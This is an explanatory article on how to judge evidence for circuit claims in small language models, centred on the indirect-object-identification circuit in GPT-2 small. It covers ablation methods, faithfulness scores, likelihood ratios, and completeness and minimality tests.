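# Measuring the Strength of Evidence for Circuits in Small Language Models

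## What a circuit claim says and what would count as evidence for it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out, part by part, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. One of its main products is the circuit, a small subset of a network's parts that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that is tiny by current standards, so experiments on it take little computing power. Some claims about published circuits are far more ambitious than others, and the standards for judging them are still evolving, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The survey cites recent calls for claims that others can reproduce and could in principle refute.

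### GPT-2 small as a graph

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every part of the model reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of the original token's representation and the outputs of all earlier parts.

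Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head can read from the stream at "Mary", early in a sentence, and write to the stream at the last word. Its query and key determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and its value determines what information it moves from them. Multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of simple artificial neurons, process each token's stream separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads. Researchers label a head by its layer and its number, counting from zero, so head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final token into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher predicted probability of coming next.

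Since all parts add to the same stream, a head in layer 2 can directly influence a head in layer 9. In the model's computational graph, each part is a node and each direct influence is an edge. *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) reports 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, plus one node each for the input and the output. Counting each head's query, key and value as three separate inputs gives exactly the reported number of edges.

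A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. The researcher decides how fine the graph should be. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) lists this choice as a separate step in circuit research, because the same model can also be represented with a node for each neuron, or with a node for each head at each token position.

### The Mary and John sentence

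The running example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose this task because it is natural English and follows a simple rule, which is to give whichever of the two names is not the subject of the last clause. They generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random.

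Their main measure is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model assigns "Mary", the correct name, a higher probability than "John", and each extra unit multiplies the odds of "Mary" over "John" by about 2.7. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and assigned the correct name the higher probability 99.3% of the time. At a difference of 3.56, the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name's average probability was only 49% because the model also assigns probability to tokens other than the two names.

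Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Parts of the model that only make names in general more likely don't affect it, because they raise both logits equally. Contributions to it also roughly add up, so a head that contributes a little changes it a little. However, the difference can grow either because the "Mary" logit rises or because the "John" logit falls. In an experiment that starts from a prompt where "John" is the favoured answer, any crude damage to the model lowers the "John" logit and looks like progress towards "Mary".

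### Taking parts away and putting them back

Researchers test whether head 9.9 matters for the sentence by removing its output and measuring how the logit difference changes. This is called ablation, and it requires another value in place of the removed output.

Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros. Later parts of the model may depend on that head's usual average output, so removing it can disturb the model for reasons unrelated to names. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.

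Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies between those prompts and keeps whatever they share. An average over Mary-and-John sentences would remove the names but keep the fact that one of them occurs twice, which the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", separately for each template to preserve the grammar.

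Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output from a run on one such sentence. Conmy and colleagues report the argument for this method, which is that replacing the output with zeros or an average can push the model into states that no real text would produce.

Resample ablation is one form of activation patching, in which researchers store the output of one part of the model during a run on one prompt and paste it into a run on another. Pasting from the Alice, Bob and Charlie run into the Mary and John run ("noising") tests whether the part is necessary for the model's preference for "Mary". Pasting the other way ("denoising") tests whether the part is sufficient to restore that preference.

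The two directions can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with imaginary parts A, B and C. If C works only when A and B both do, noising A breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone restores nothing, because B is still corrupted. If C works when either A or B does, denoising A is enough to restore the behaviour, but noising A alone changes nothing. An experimenter who patches one part at a time in one direction can therefore miss a part that the model uses. Path patching applies the same method to edges, replacing only the signal that one part sends to another.

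The pair of prompts determines which parts of the model a patching experiment can detect. Suppose the replacement sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". Both names are still there and the right answer is now "John", so patching identifies parts that respond to which name occurs twice. A part that only signals that a name should come next gives much the same output on both sentences, so the experiment will miss it even if the model relies on it heavily.

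### The circuit that Wang and colleagues found

The rule for the task has three steps: find the names, suppress the one that occurs twice, and copy the one that is left. To look for heads that carry out these steps, Wang and colleagues used path patching to find heads that directly change the logits, then heads that feed those heads, and so on back towards the input. They found 26 heads in seven classes. *CircuitKIT* (2026), the paper for a circuit-discovery toolkit, calls IOI the most-replicated task in the literature. It also uses the head-by-head labels to check whether algorithms find the right heads.

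| Class | Heads | Role in the Mary and John sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal that the name has occurred already |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the record at "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", pick up the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
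| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The 26 heads are 18% of the model's heads. Each contributes to the circuit only at particular tokens, and if every pairing of a head with a token position counts as a separate node, the circuit is only 1.1% of the nodes. Whether a circuit counts as small therefore depends on how the researcher defines the graph's nodes.

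The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues kept intact in all their main experiments. When they did knock out every MLP after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model now gave "John" the higher logit. Their claim is therefore about 26 attention heads working with the MLPs intact. With the other heads ablated, those 26 preserve 87% of the full model's logit difference.

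### Three claims of rising strength

"GPT-2 small has an IOI circuit" can mean at least three things. An influence claim is that the circuit's heads affect the model's choice between "Mary" and "John". A sufficiency claim is that they produce that choice without task information from the other heads. An algorithm claim is that they produce it by finding the names, suppressing the repeated one and copying the other.

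If ablating a head changes the logit difference, this shows that the head influences the logit difference on those prompts under that kind of ablation, but little more. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compare common interpretability claims with the evidence researchers usually offer for them. They describe the usual evidence for circuits as "an intervention effect for the chosen ablation, not yet a unique localisation".

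To test a sufficiency claim, researchers instead keep the circuit and ablate its complement, which is everything else in the graph they are testing. A good result shows that this set of heads works, but not that it is the only set that would. There are roughly 10^28 ways to pick 26 heads out of 144, so researchers can test only a tiny fraction of them. The result also doesn't show that the model needs every head in the set. If either of two heads would do, a circuit containing both passes the test, and a circuit containing only one may pass too.

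The algorithm claim needs a different kind of experiment. Conmy and colleagues treat it as a later step, in which researchers who have already isolated the subgraph form and test hypotheses about what each node does. A score for the whole circuit cannot settle those hypotheses. For example, the S-inhibition heads might pass on the name "John" as the one to avoid, or only the position in the sentence where "John" first appeared. In both cases, the same 26 heads output "Mary" on the ordinary sentence, and the score is identical. Only prompts that vary the name and the position independently can distinguish the two hypotheses.

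Researchers call this problem identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states that recovering the true algorithm requires evidence that singles it out. Often the evidence only narrows the candidates to a group of explanations that fit equally well, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class. Scientists then tend to prefer the simplest explanation, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that simplicity does not always leave just one candidate.

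### Effect size and strength of evidence

The strength of the evidence for a circuit claim depends on how likely the same result would have been if the claim were false. Effect size measures how far the logit difference falls when the circuit is removed, or how much of it survives when only the circuit is kept, so a large effect is not necessarily strong evidence.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits of heads and MLPs for six tasks, including IOI, in five models larger than GPT-2 small. On five of the six tasks, ablating the circuit reduced accuracy clearly more than ablating a random set with the same number and mix of parts. They then compared each task's own circuit with the circuits for the other tasks. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the other tasks'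 circuits did on average; with another method, the difference was 5.4 points. The accuracy loss is therefore decent evidence against the idea that ablating any random set of parts would do as much harm, but hardly any evidence against the idea that these parts serve many tasks alike.

Evidence, then, is always evidence for a claim over some rival, and philosophers of science have a standard way to express how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* states it as the law of likelihood: a result supports one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the one than under the other, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. For a circuit:

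likelihood ratio = P(result, if the claim is true) ÷ P(result, if the rival is true)

A ratio of 1 means that the result cannot tell the two apart. Above 1 it favours the claim, and below 1 the rival.

How strongly a score of 87% supports a circuit claim depends partly on how often random circuits score as high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a circuit which really does the task preserves at least 87% of the behaviour nine times out of ten, and that random circuits of the same size preserve 80% on average, with one in four reaching 87%. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.25, or 3.6. A reader who began with odds of 1 to 10 on the claim should end with odds of 3.6 to 10, a probability of about 26%, and should still think the claim is probably wrong. If random circuits instead preserve 20% on average and only one in a thousand reaches 87%, the same effect size gives a likelihood ratio of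 900, and the same reader should end up about 99% sure of the claim.

The rival hypothesis also has to account for how the researcher found the circuit. If a search scored a thousand random circuits and kept the best, the chance that at least one reached 87% is about 63%, even though each alone had a one in a thousand chance. The likelihood ratio then drops from 900 to about 1.4. Another rival is the same circuit without its backup heads, which do little while the name movers are working. A score of 87% may provide almost no evidence for the full circuit over this smaller one, because both should score well.

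The denominator of the likelihood ratio is fairly easy to estimate when the rival is a random circuit, because researchers can draw such circuits and score them. The numerator is harder to estimate. The claim "these heads do the task" doesn't by itself determine how probable a score of 87% is, so someone has to specify what scores to expect from true circuits. Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014), which rejects the law as an account of evidence, makes the related point that the law's defenders generally restrict it to simple hypotheses, which assign a definite probability to every possible result.

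Ranking circuits by likelihood ratio is also difficult because the same ratio need not mean the same amount of evidence in two different applications. *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) attributes this objection to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who had himself put forward the law of likelihood. The article agrees that the problem is real but argues that proper calibration can solve it. Without calibration, a ratio of 10 for an IOI circuit and a ratio of 10 for another circuit each favour the claim over its own rival, but they do not show that the two claims are equally well supported.

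## Faithfulness: how much of the behaviour the circuit preserves

When Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads and ablated all the others, they were measuring faithfulness, which is how closely a circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour. For IOI the usual formula is a ratio:

faithfulness = circuit's mean logit difference ÷ full model's mean logit difference

Wang and colleagues found that the circuit's logit difference was about 3.10, 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56. Its faithfulness is therefore 87%, and it favours "Mary" over "John" by about 22 to 1, compared with 35 to 1 for the full model.

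Faithfulness can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. On average, a circuit at 0% scores the two names equally, one below 0% scores "John" higher, and one above 100% scores "Mary" higher by a wider margin than the full model does. Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit matches the model, not how well it performs the task, so a circuit at 120% is as far from the model as one at 80%.

### Other ways to compare a circuit with the model

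The logit difference depends on only two tokens, so a circuit can match it and still get the rest of the vocabulary wrong. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 49%, "John" 1.4% and all other tokens together 49.6%, while the circuit gives them 70%, 2% and 28%. "Mary" is 35 times as probable as "John" in both cases, so the faithfulness on this sentence is 100%. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distribution and does register the change:

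KL divergence = Σ p(t) × ln(p(t) ÷ q(t))

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit assign to token t, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical. In the example it is about 0.10, if all the other tokens count as one outcome. Conmy and colleagues use KL divergence in ACDC, their discovery algorithm, which tests each edge in turn and discards it if removing it barely changes the output. But KL divergence also penalises a circuit for differences outside the claim, such as how likely the model is to continue with "the" instead of a name.

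Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the right answer. It doesn't measure how strongly the circuit favours that answer, so a circuit that halved the logit difference on every prompt would lose no accuracy. Accuracy also depends on which answers are compared. GPT-2 small nearly always scores the right name above the wrong one, but *Certified Circuits* (2026) uses a harder test, counting a prompt as correct only if the right name scores above every other token in the vocabulary.

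Some tasks have many right answers. In the greater-than task, for example, the model has to continue "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. Researchers can compute a task-specific probability score by adding the probabilities of the valid endings and subtracting those of the invalid ones.

A circuit can score well on all of these measures and still fail to reproduce the model's mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 IOI prompts and found 884 on which it preferred the wrong name. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit matched the model on 99.5% of its correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. Overall agreement was still almost 99% because errors were so rare. Part of the gap could arise because the model's errors tend to be near-ties, which a small disturbance can flip. But when Zhang and colleagues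 compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, a gap remained for every IOI circuit they tested.

### Six choices behind one score

Even when the measure is fixed, the score depends on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices about how to do it.

Granularity is the size of the parts, which may be whole layers, individual heads and MLPs, each head's separate query, key and value inputs, or single neurons. The component type is what the experimenter ablates, which can be a node, an edge or a whole path from input to output. Tests on whole paths are the most specific, but they are often impractical because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

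The replacement value can be zero, random noise, a mean or the output on another prompt. Token positions also matter, because a head may belong to a circuit only at certain positions. Head 2.2, for example, belongs to the IOI circuit only at "went". An experimenter can keep to these positions or treat each head as one unit across the whole sentence.

The remaining choices are the direction of patching and the set of parts to patch, and together they produce four tests:

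| Input sentence | Parts patched | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Circuit, with values from Alice, Bob and Charlie | The preference for "Mary" disappears |
| Mary and John | Complement, with values from Alice, Bob and Charlie | The preference for "Mary" survives |
| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Circuit, with values from Mary and John | A preference for "Mary" appears |
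| Alice, Bob and Charlie | Complement, with values from Mary and John | No preference for "Mary" appears |

Researchers have used both the second and third tests to measure faithfulness, but the tests are not equivalent. When researchers patch the circuit's activations into a run on the other sentence, information about Mary and John can leave the circuit's heads along any edge, including edges outside the circuit. Ablating all edges outside the circuit blocks those routes.

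Miller and colleagues also tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies. No two of them made the same six choices.

| Task or study | Parts | Component | Replacement | Positions | Direction and set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Resample | All | Restore circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Resample | Specific | Restore circuit |
| IOI | Heads | Node (path for discovery) | Mean | Specific | Ablate complement |
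| ACDC | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Resample | All | Ablate complement |
| Docstring | Heads | Node | Resample | All (specific for discovery) | Restore circuit |
| Greater-than | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | All | Ablate complement |
| Sports players | Heads, MLPs | Path | Resample | Specific | Ablate complement |

In the docstring task, a small four-layer model fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. In the sports-players task, the larger Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport a famous athlete plays. Some of the differences between studies are small. For example, the greater-than and sports-players studies differ only in token positions. The classification also isn't entirely certain. The table lists resample ablation for the sports-players study, but *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, a forum post in which Miller and colleagues summarise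 their paper, describes that study as using mean ablation.

### The IOI circuit under other settings

Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit under different settings to see how much these choices matter. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of edges between heads but tested it by ablating nodes. Node ablation leaves in place some edges that the claimed circuit does not include, such as those from the previous token heads directly to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the claimed circuit and kept to the claimed token positions, the average score was close to 150% and the median was well over 100%.

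At 150% the logit difference would be about 5.3, and the circuit would favour "Mary" by about 200 to 1 instead of 35 to 1. The extra edges must therefore have been lowering the logit difference on balance. Miller and colleagues find the result concerning because this setting most closely matches the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed.

Extra edges can also raise a circuit's score. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping all outgoing edges of the circuit's nodes raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the discovery algorithm had selected. A node-level score can therefore be higher or lower than the edge-level score, so it can't serve as a cautious estimate of it.

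Ablating with resampled outputs instead of means lowered the IOI score. The drop was statistically significant for node ablation (p = 0.00001) but not for edge ablation. The sports-players task suggests why resampling can lower scores more. When everything in the model is mean-ablated, it picks the right sport out of three about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. When everything is resampled from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, its accuracy is 0%, because the replacement values point to a particular wrong answer.

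Ablating at every token position, instead of following the positions the circuit specifies, also consistently lowered the IOI score. In the docstring task, following the specified positions lowered the score instead. Some settings in the IOI tests took the score below 0%, which would mean that the isolated circuit ranks the wrong name above the correct one.

Faithfulness also depends on the order of the names in the prompt. The Mary and John sentence has the order ABBA, where A is the right answer and B the other name. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. Miller and colleagues found higher faithfulness on BABA prompts, and the 87% averages over both orders. The discrepancy also appears in circuits other than the one Wang and colleagues found by hand. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for GPT-2 circuits that keep 5% of the edges,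 selected by edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates each edge's effect from gradients. A circuit discovered on ABBA prompts scored lower on ABBA (−0.12) than on BABA (0.20).

The score also rose steadily with the number of three-name sentences in the mean. The paper estimates that Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven sentences per template. The forum post finds that about four are enough to reproduce the 87%, and suggests that the number was this small by accident, because the published code divides the requested number of sentences among all the templates. Miller and colleagues hypothesize that a mean over so few sentences is still biased towards particular names and pushes the model towards particular wrong answers. If so, the 87% partly reflects noise in the replacement values, and averaging over more sentences would have given a higher figure.

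Zhang and colleagues later tested the same circuit alongside three that algorithms had found. Edge Pruning, one of these algorithms, uses optimisation to learn which edges to keep, and EAP-IG is a refinement of EAP. Zhang and colleagues corrected their scores for what a fully ablated model achieves, so the scores are not directly comparable with the original 87%.

| Circuit | Size | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
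|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 95.6% | 64.4% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 116.7% | 88.7% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 98.7% | 90.5% |
| Edge Pruning (three runs) | 256 to 268 edges | 148.6% | 100.2% |

The replacement value changes the ranking as well as the scores. Under mean ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits are the furthest from 100% and the 26 heads rank second, behind EAP-IG. Under resample ablation, the Edge Pruning circuits are almost exactly at 100% and the 26 heads rank last. Two studies that each used a different one of these ablations would therefore disagree about which circuit is the most faithful.

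### Averages and single prompts

Two researchers can also get different scores from identical measurements, depending on when they take the average. Consider two prompts:

| | Full model's difference | Circuit's difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 200% |
| Average | 2.25 | 2 | 137.5% |

Dividing the averages gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%, while averaging the two percentages gives 137.5%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues averaged the percentages and got substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit.

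Dividing the averages weights each prompt in proportion to the full model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts eight times as much as the second. Averaging the percentages weights all prompts equally, but a prompt on which the model is almost undecided can then produce an enormous percentage. If the model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the score is 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They consider averaging the percentages more natural, but it is very sensitive to such prompts. Dividing the averages avoids that problem, but neither method shows that the circuit undershot on one prompt and overshot on the other.

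Cancellation of this kind is common in the IOI results. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and few prompts scored close to 100%. Some variation is present even without ablation. Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, noted in a forum comment that the full model's logit difference has a standard deviation of around 30% of its mean. That alone wouldn't lower faithfulness if the circuit's logit difference rose and fell with the model's. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used KL divergence and resample ablation to find the prompts on which circuit and model diverge most. The IOI and docstring circuits failed to behave like the full model even on ordinary prompts from their own tasks. The 87% is therefore an average over many prompts and doesn't show how the circuit will behave on any one of them.

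### An unreliable score or several different questions

These results suggest that faithfulness scores are unreliable. If the same circuit can score 87% or 150% depending on choices that most readers would skip over, the score reflects the experimenter's choices as much as it reflects GPT-2 small. A researcher who can choose the settings after seeing the results can also pick the ones that make the circuit look better. A high score is then probable whether or not the claim about the circuit is true, so its likelihood ratio moves towards 1.

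Miller and colleagues give more weight to another interpretation, that each ablation defines a different task. Under zero ablation, a circuit has to supply the general signal that a name should come next. Mean ablation over three-name sentences leaves that signal in place, so the circuit only has to choose between names. In tiny models whose circuits are known by construction, they found that the correct set of edges depended on which ablation defined it.

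A commenter on the forum post went further, arguing that a clear enough question always has a correct ablation. Another pointed out that "mean ablation" doesn't define a question until the researcher specifies which text to average over. An average over ordinary web text would also remove the signal for a name, much as zero ablation does. Miller and colleagues agreed that their wording had been imprecise.

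Mean and resample ablation may not measure different things. Write f(x, y) for the model's output when the circuit processes sentence x and the rest of the model has the values y from some other sentence. One commenter argued that both methods approximate the average of f(x, y) over many possible y, and that they take little compute. Resample ablation computes f(x, y) for a single y, which is noisy. Mean ablation computes f(x, average y), which would equal that average if the model were linear. Neural networks are not linear, so the two methods can disagree even when a researcher uses them to measure the same thing. If the commenter is right, a gap like the one between 95.6% and 64.4% in Zhang and colleagues' results could be partly approximation error.

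Each interpretation is right about some of the choices. The claim determines whether to ablate nodes or edges, and at which positions. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit of edges by ablating edges, and a circuit with specified positions by ablating at those positions. Zero ablation and mean ablation over three-name sentences also test different things, and a claim should specify which one it is about. But no claim about GPT-2 small depends on whether the experimenter averaged over four sentences or 400. Variation from that choice is measurement error, which larger samples can reduce.

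A complete claim for the IOI circuit might be: "When we replace the outputs of all other heads, and of these 26 heads outside their listed positions, with their means over three-name sentences of the same template, the circuit preserves 87% of the mean logit difference across both name orders." This is narrower than "the circuit explains 87% of the behaviour", but another laboratory could check it.

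### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to make the choice of replacement value less arbitrary. They ask how well the model could have performed without a given part. Replacing a head's output can do harm by deletion, which removes information that later parts need, or by what they call spoofing, which inserts false information. For example, an output from the Alice sentence may lead later heads to treat the Mary sentence as if it were about Alice. It may also conflict with information about Mary from other heads and put the model in a state it never encountered in training. Only the harm from deletion shows how much the head's information matters.

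Their solution is to replace the head's output with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model and the full model

Li and Janson use KL divergence as the loss in their circuit tests. Since a* is the same for every sentence, it can't carry information about which names appear in a particular sentence. No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the mean and improve it with gradient descent.

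No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average than the best constant. If the replacement is random, its expected loss is an average of the losses of many constants, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. Any additional damage from zero, mean or resample ablation must therefore come from spoofing, because the best constant removes just as much information about the input.

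Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each head and MLP in GPT-2 small separately on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. It did 17.7% as much as what they call resample ablation, which takes the replacement from another sentence of the same task, and 88.9% as much as what they call counterfactual ablation, which takes it from a matching three-name sentence. If their account is correct, most of a typical head's apparent importance under the older, task-independent methods comes from damage done by the replacement value.

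Li and Janson found similar results for whole circuits. At 1,000 edges, their best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 62% lower than the best one under mean ablation and 32% lower than the best one under counterfactual ablation. They also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with the best circuits found by a search algorithm. Under the other methods, the algorithm found smaller circuits with a KL divergence 84% to 85% lower. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a KL divergence only 29% lower. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method because careful human analysis has arguably found the important parts. But this reasoning holds only if the human circuit is right, which is what a faithfulness test is meant to check.

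Zhang and colleagues' four kinds of circuit scored between 86.9% and 98.5% under optimal ablation, compared with 95.6% to 148.6% under mean ablation. Under optimal ablation, none overshot the full model, and the scores depended less on the method used to find the circuit. The 26 heads scored 90.6%, below their 95.6% under mean ablation. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees the lowest KL divergence but not the best logit difference. The fitted constants also didn't help with the model's mistakes, of which the circuit reproduced only 10.0%.

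Optimal ablation also has drawbacks. The best constants depend on which other parts are ablated, so a researcher has to fit them again for every circuit. Zhang and colleagues used roughly 10,000 training steps for each IOI circuit. The need to refit also rules out algorithms such as ACDC, which would need a new fit for every edge they consider. A more basic objection is that the constants are fitted to the full model's answers on the task, so they can supply anything that all the prompts have in common, such as the signal for a name. A high score therefore shows that the circuit can do the task when the ablated parts are set to the most favourable constants, but not that it can do so with the activations GPT-2 small normally provides.

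### How recent studies report ablation

Studies from 2025 and 2026 still share no default ablation method. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) mean-ablates everything outside the circuit, Li and Subramani use zero ablation in their main experiments, and *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces each ablated edge's signal with the one from a corrupted prompt.

More papers now check whether their conclusions survive a change of ablation method. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and came to the same conclusions. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests its method for finding backup heads in the IOI circuit with zeros, means, resampled outputs and random noise. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four, while ablating one head at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753. In *Function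 Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learns from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating a group of heads returned it to ordinary addition on every prompt, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value specific to each prompt. These results concern the ranking of heads or the effect of removing a few of them. Keeping only a small circuit means replacing most of the model, so the choice of replacement values can matter far more.

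The checks in *Circuit Condensation* show how much the replacement rule can affect a circuit's accuracy. Its circuits come from models trained further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. Switching to mean ablation reduced the accuracy of the docstring circuits in two models to 0.00, while the one in a third model still scored 0.92. The paper therefore uses one replacement rule for all its size comparisons, and states that its edge counts don't imply that a circuit would work with all other activity set to zero.

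*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends its use of mean ablation on different grounds, arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so mean ablation should seldom make a circuit look better than it is. The IOI circuit's scores above 100% are a reason for caution, because they show that mean ablation can also strengthen a behaviour. The paper also reports that performance collapses when the circuits themselves are ablated, and it describes the circuits as still far from maximally faithful.

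## Completeness and minimality: what is missing and what is superfluous

A circuit can be perfectly faithful and still leave out half of what the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate pathways, C₁ and C₂, that each compute the answer "Mary", and either one is enough for the model to output it. A circuit containing only C₁ gives the right answer on every prompt, so its faithfulness is 100%. But switching off C₁ in the full model would not change the output, because C₂ still produces the answer.

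Wang and colleagues use this example to motivate two further criteria, completeness and minimality. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains only what the task needs.

### Removing the same heads from circuit and model

M is the full model, C is the circuit, F is the mean logit difference, and K is any set of heads taken from the circuit. C \ K is the circuit without the heads in K, and M \ K is the full model without them.

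incompleteness under K = | F(C \ K) − F(M \ K) |

A circuit is complete if this gap is small for every K, meaning that removing any set of the circuit's heads affects the circuit and the model similarly. In the example, K = C₁ reveals the missing pathway, because removing C₁ leaves nothing in the circuit while the model still has C₂. If K is empty, the gap measures faithfulness, and it is 0.46 for the IOI circuit.

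The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues instead tested ten random subsets, each class of heads, and subsets found by a greedy search for the worst cases. The search starts with an empty K, then repeatedly draws ten of the circuit's remaining heads at random and moves one of them into K. According to the paper, the search aims to make the gap as large as possible, but the printed algorithm picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score.

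For comparison, they ran the same tests on a naive circuit of 13 heads. It has the name movers, S-inhibition heads and previous token heads, plus two induction heads and two duplicate token heads, but no backup or negative name movers.

| Heads removed from both | Gap for the 26-head circuit | Gap for the naive circuit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Random subsets | Small | Large |
| Whole classes | Small | Large |
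| Greedy search | Up to 3.09 | Similarly large |

The naive circuit is more faithful than the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness is a poor guide to whether parts are missing. The random and class tests do distinguish the two circuits, and they are useful evidence for the 26-head circuit over the naive one, which has 13 heads. But the 26-head circuit fails the greedy test badly, with a gap almost as large as the model's logit difference of 3.56. Adding 13 heads to the naive circuit did not fix whatever problem this test detects.

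The greedy sets are hard to interpret because they mix heads from several classes. All four sets that the paper lists include at least one previous token head and at least one induction head, which together signal the repeated name. The circuit may be missing another mechanism that the model uses to detect the repetition. Four sets are too few to establish this, and Wang and colleagues left the question to future work.

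### The backup name movers

GPT-2 small has something close to the second pathway in the example. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching in the ablated model showed that other heads, which had contributed only slightly before, now produced most of the logit difference. The researchers kept the eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary.

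Only four of these eight backup name movers behave much like ordinary name movers. Two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly copy "John", the wrong answer. The negative name movers also help compensate for the ablation by suppressing "Mary" less, and one of them, head 10.7, begins to promote it.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) explains the negative heads and the backup heads differently. The negative heads suppress a name that earlier heads are already copying, so they attend to "Mary" less once the name movers are removed. The backup heads attend to "Mary" more, because the name movers' output normally prevents this. The evidence about the backup heads comes from the model's weights, which show how strongly a name mover's output can influence later heads' attention.

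Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that knocking out one attention layer causes another to increase its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair by comparing a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 directly but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

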